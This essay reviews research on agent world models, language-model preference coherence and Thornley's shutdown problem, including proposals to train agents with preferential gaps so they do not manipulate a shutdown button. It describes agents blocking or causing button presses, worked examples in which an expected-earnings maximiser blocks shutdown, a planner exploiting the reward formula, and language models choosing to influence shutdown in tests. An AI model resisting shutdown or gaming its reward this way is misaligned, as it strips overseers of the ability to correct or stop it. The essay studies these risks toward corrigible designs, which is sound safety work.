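Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that some capable agents must have learned how their environment works, however their developers built them. The theorem covers agents that take a goal as input, such as "reach this state, then that one", in environments with finitely many states where the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves every goal up to a certain length nearly as reliably as possible, its choices contain an approximate model of the environment. The approximation improves as the goals get longer and the agent gets more reliable.

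The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose that turning a key opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can succeed either by making the door open at most k times in 100 attempts or by making it open more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A capable agent commits to more than k when k is 60 and to at most k when k is 80. Its choice changes when k is close to 70, so the probability can be inferred from its choices without looking inside the network. An agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals can do well without knowing such probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to it.

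A model of the environment doesn't by itself rank outcomes. It includes the fact that the key works 70% of the time, but the goal determines whether an open door is better than a closed one. Given the goal of keeping the door shut, the same agent would use the same 70% to make the opposite choice. Its choices in the test do follow an ordering, but that ordering ranks options by their chance of achieving the current goal, so it changes when the goal changes.

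The theorem therefore supports the part of Herd's argument that says broad capability requires knowledge an agent could use for planning. It does not imply that the agent scores outcomes with a fixed function, or that any such function would resemble the reward the agent trained on.

### Coherent preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a fixed ranking in the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, they gave models pairs of outcomes described in text and asked which they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing X over Y is then

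Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose X 84% of the time.

Larger and more capable models had more decisive preferences, and their choices fitted the formula better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Cycles were rare among the largest models. All of these are language models without a separate scorer, so the trend is some of the best evidence that coherence increases with capability even when the basic design stays the same.

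The evidence is better for transitivity than for completeness. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so they could not decline to rank them. If a model always picks whichever outcome is listed first, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent. It might instead have a preferential gap, but detecting one would require a trial that slightly improves one of the outcomes, like the accountant's raise.

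A good fit to the formula does not rule out gaps either. Suppose a model picks the accountant's job with the raise over the same job without it 95% of the time, but picks either of them over the clown's job about half the time. If all three outcomes have a variance of 0.5, and the clown's job has the same average utility as the accountant's job without the raise, the formula predicts that the model will also pick the job with the raise over the clown's job 95% of the time. Setting the variance of the clown's job to 100 lowers that prediction to 57%, close to what the model does. The fitted utilities would then give a complete ranking of the jobs, and the gap would appear only as an unusually large variance.

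*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises the forced choice used in *Utility Engineering*. One of the most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* was that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found that this result depended on how the question was asked, and that GPT-4o usually gave a neutral answer when it was allowed to. Some of the decisiveness in the original experiment may therefore come from the forced choice.

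Even if the unequal valuations were genuine, OpenAI probably never rewarded the model for them. They could have come from its pretraining text, or from reward training generalising in an unintended way. A language model's preferences can become more coherent as it becomes more capable without matching its reward more closely.

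## What follows for shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences

If capable agents end up with complete preferences, two of Thornley's three shutdown theorems could apply to them, whether or not their preferences match the reward. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. An agent with no preferences would have no reason to influence whether the button is pressed, but it would be useless.

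### Where the theorems use completeness

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Thorstad lists six conditions on the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It favours a higher chance of a lottery it prefers.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between lotteries if it is indifferent between them.
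- It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- It cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the agent interferes. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it reliably interferes, because interfering makes that outcome more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it reliably tries to get the button pressed.

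Completeness isn't among the six conditions. The theorem describes agents that have a preference between an outcome in which the button is pressed and one in which it isn't, but leaves open whether a given agent has such a preference. The second theorem addresses that question, and its proof depends on completeness.

Thornley gives a simple version of the proof. A useful agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. Suppose it prefers a long trajectory that earns $5 to a long one that earns $4, and take any short trajectory. If the agent has no preference between the short trajectory and the $5 one, completeness means that it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer the short one to the $4 one, which is worse than the $5 one. If it has no preference between the short trajectory and the $4 one, it must prefer the $5 one to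 the short one for the same reason. So the agent has a preference between the short trajectory and at least one of the long ones.

A more discriminating agent has more preferences between short and long trajectories. If it ranks 100 long trajectories with no ties, it can be indifferent between a given short trajectory and at most one of them, so it has a preference in at least 99 of the 100 comparisons. Each such preference can give it a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown. Under the third theorem, which also assumes completeness, more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

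One can also avoid the conclusion without rejecting completeness. Thorstad argues that a human request to shut down changes the situation, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent to defying one. But Thornley thinks it may be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering, because people may miss some tampering and reward it by mistake.

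### Which agents have complete preferences

A planner that always carries out its highest-scoring plan has complete preferences over the plans it scores, even if the scores are wrong. Inaccurate scores might make the planner seek shutdown rather than avoid it, but it would still have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed.

Whether a planner that samples its actions has a preference by Thornley's test can depend on the temperature. In the earlier example, MuZero with a temperature of 1 would pick option A 82% of the time after 100 simulations, which is too unreliable to count as a preference. Developers could make the choice reliable by lowering the temperature, without changing the scores.

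A model-free policy can have small preferential gaps even after training on an ordinary reward. Take the best policy under a penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every option the same probability, and say that it prefers one of two options if it picks that option at least 95% of the time. It prefers a reward of 13 to a reward of 10, because it picks the 13 just over 95% of the time. But it picks 11 over 10 only 73% of the time and 13 over 11 only 88% of the time, so it has no preference between the 10 and the 11, and still has none after we improve the 10 to a 13, which is a preferential gap. Improving the 10 to 14 or more closes the gap. Gaps this small would not keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button when much more reward was at stake.

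### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The agent should reliably choose the better of two long trajectories, but no improvement should make it reliably choose a long trajectory over a short one, or the reverse.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to produce this pattern. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, an episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one.

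The agent plays a series of 64 episodes in the same grid, and its observations don't tell it which episode it is in. In episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. With λ = 0.9, each repetition of a length lowers its reward by 10% relative to the other length. After ten long episodes, for example, the multiplier is 0.59 for another long episode and 1.69 for a short one.

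Thornley and colleagues used REINFORCE to train ten agents on this reward and ten on the plain coin values, with a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. They measured *usefulness*, the fraction of the available coin value that an agent collects given the length it chose, and *neutrality*, the entropy in bits of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

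The agents trained on coin values almost always pressed the button and collected the coin worth 3. Their neutrality was 0.20, about what a 97–3 split would give. The agents trained on the new reward had a neutrality of 0.99, which corresponds to a nearly even split between pressing and not pressing. They collected the coin worth 3 after pressing the button and the coin worth 2 otherwise. Usefulness was similar, at 0.94 for the first group and 0.90 for the second, and the two groups learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

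The reward did not have to balance the two lengths exactly. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time.

These random choices could show indifference rather than gaps. In one grid, agents reliably chose a long episode with a 2-coin over a long episode with a 1-coin, but chose randomly between the long episode with the 2-coin and a short one with a 1-coin. In another grid, agents chose randomly between a long and a short episode with a 1-coin each. A single agent that did all of this would have a gap, but Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so they infer that a single agent would behave this way.

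### From random lengths to leaving the button alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing randomly between lengths wouldn't make an agent likely to resist shutdown half the time, because outside simple grids an agent can't choose a length directly. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, so it can only change the probabilities. They argue that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel.

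Adding probabilities to an example from Thornley shows how this would work. An agent earns money until it shuts down, and can spend its first step blocking the shutdown button:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | $1 | $3 | 10% | $1.20 |
| Block the button | $0 | $2 | 90% | $1.80 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings blocks the button. An agent with Thornley's preferences compares the earnings separately for each trajectory length. Leaving the button alone earns a dollar more than blocking it at both lengths, so this agent leaves it alone.

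The argument applies only if resisting shutdown uses something the agent could put toward its goals. Thornley and colleagues think it almost always will, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power. They also prove that an agent that gives something up to shift probability between such outcomes follows a policy that is worse by its own standards than another it could follow, because it could have made the same shift without giving anything up by changing its random choices elsewhere.

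Thorstad discusses a 2026 extension by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who used neural networks and tested them on new tasks. They trained agents with PPO and A2C, another actor-critic method, and fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion weights each. The language models chose among written descriptions of four options, two short and two long, with one good and one bad option of each length.

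| Agent trained on the new reward | Usefulness on new tasks | Neutrality on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On new grids, the PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained on coin values. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly helped prevent overfitting.

They also gave the language models 500 choices like the one in the table about blocking the button. Influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. Training had not included choices with uncertain lengths, but the average probability of influencing shutdown still fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

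Some of what the models learned therefore carried over to lotteries, but an agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never choose to influence shutdown here. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score for every length, so part of its change may have been a general aversion to influencing shutdown. The models' answers to questions about hypothetical situations are weaker evidence than their behaviour as agents would be.

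Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents perform worse. The usefulness measure does not capture this, because it compares the value of the coins an agent collects only with the most it could collect in an episode of the length it chose. In the original grid, an agent that always presses the button collects coins worth 3 per episode, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The gap can grow without limit, and in many real tasks people would want the agent to run longer.

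### What a planner would do with the same reward

The reward in these experiments is an ordinary number, so it gives a complete ordering of the possible series of episodes. The agents learned to choose randomly because they couldn't tell the episodes apart. In a series of two episodes, an agent that always collects the best coin for the length it chooses earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949 if it repeats a length and 1 + 1.054 = 2.054 if it switches. An agent without memory can't plan to switch, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time, which earns 2.001 on average.

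A planner that remembers earlier episodes can plan the switch. Over a longer series, it can do much better by saving up the neglected length. Each time it chooses a long episode, the multiplier for a short one rises by about 5%, and nothing caps the increase. The formula gives these totals for 64 episodes:

| How the agent chooses lengths | Total reward |
|---|---|
| The same length every time | 18.8 |
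| Strict alternation | 65.7 |
| A coin flip every time | 66.9 on average |
| One length 51 times, then the other 13 times | 160.0 |

The last row shows the best possible plan. After the first episode, moving a choice of the more common length ahead of a choice of the less common one never lowers the total, so the repeated choices should come first. Trying each possible switching point then gives 51.

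This planner would have strong preferences between episode lengths. If its first 51 episodes were all long, then in the 52nd it would earn a reward of 0.07 for collecting every coin in another long episode, but 0.15 for collecting just 1% of the coins in a short one. It would give up almost all the coins to end the episode early. This is an inference from the reward formula, since Thornley and colleagues did not test planners.

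The calculation also raises a problem for the proof that an even split is optimal for an agent without memory. An even split is optimal over two episodes, but over 64 episodes the formula gives an average total of 67.6 for choosing one length 70% of the time, compared with 66.9 for an even split. The trained agents still ended up close to an even split, so the problem may matter little in practice, but a shorter series or a cap on the multiplier would be safer.

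The planner's advantage comes from memory as well as planning. A model-free policy that remembered earlier episodes could learn the same strategy, much as the recurrent network in Gwern's example learned to switch arms. A planner without memory couldn't carry out the strategy, but it still wouldn't have preferential gaps. If it scored the two lengths equally, it would be indifferent between them, and a slightly better coin in one would make it prefer that length. Thornley and colleagues avoided value-based methods because the standard versions can't learn to choose randomly. Turning the values into probabilities doesn't solve this, because the agent would then sometimes take bad actions within each length too.

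### How to give a planner gaps

A planner can have gaps if it uses several scorers that must agree, as with the answers rated for helpfulness and honesty. In the discussion under Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggests viewing Thornley's agent roughly this way, with one scorer for each time at which someone might press the button. In the choice about blocking the button, one scorer would compare $1 with $0 and the other $3 with $2. Both give leaving the button alone the higher score, so the planner leaves it alone.

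Petersen replies that representing the preferences exactly takes more scorers, one for every complete ranking consistent with them. Suppose someone presses the button in one trajectory and nobody does in two others, and the agent prefers the first unpressed trajectory to the second. The pressed trajectory could come first, last or in between, or tie with either of the others, which makes five rankings. All five put the first unpressed trajectory above the second, but they differ in how the pressed one compares with each.

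This design gives the planner less guidance, because the scorers will often rank plans differently. If a planner compared 512 plans and the scores were independent, two scorers would leave about seven plans that no other plan beat on every score, and three would leave about 24. The planner would then need another rule for choosing among them. Adding up the scores would restore a complete ordering.

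Another approach is to group plans by length, pick a length at random and carry out the best plan of that length. This needs only one scorer, but it has the drawback Thorstad describes, because the agent often chooses a short plan when a long one would achieve far more. It could also be dangerous outside a simple grid. After picking a long length, the planner might block the button to ensure a late shutdown. To avoid this, the planner would have to compare uncertain plans separately for each length, as in the table with the two lotteries, instead of committing to a length in advance.

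### Whether gaps survive repeated choice

Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps will either follow dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than another available strategy, or come to act as if their preferences were complete. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

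Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that prevents this. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that were worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent can still keep A or swap it for B, but it won't then swap B for A−. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers choices with uncertain outcomes, provided the agent knows which choices and outcomes might come later.

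But an agent that always refuses to swap B for A− acts as if it prefers B to A−. Petersen, in a section written with Eric Chen, argues that this does not make its preferences complete. If a mule has no preference between hay and water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but it might choose the water next time. Likewise, the agent could have taken either A or B before it chose a plan.

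Wentworth replies that what matters for shutdown is how the agent acts after it chooses a plan. It might choose a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answers that being free to choose either plan is only part of Thornley's proposal, and that other conditions are meant to stop the agent from manipulating the button. At the time, Petersen had not worked out how an agent would behave under all these conditions together.

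Unexpected offers weaken Petersen's result. Suppose the agent gives up A for B, thinking that this is its last choice, and then gets an unexpected offer to swap B for A−. To avoid ending up with something worse than A, it must refuse, even though it has no preference between B and A−. This can happen only when new options appear, and it can't constrain every choice between options the agent has no preference between. If the agent can compare options within groups but not between them, it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups.

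In Thornley's proposal, trajectories of the same length would form a group, so the agent would still be free to choose between the best trajectories of each length. That freedom might not be enough, because a real choice about shutdown could involve other trajectories. Petersen's limit on how many gaps can close also doesn't cover chance events, which Thornley's argument about the button relies on. Cullen and colleagues' tests don't resolve this, because the language models faced separate choices, and nothing they had given up earlier could affect what they chose next.
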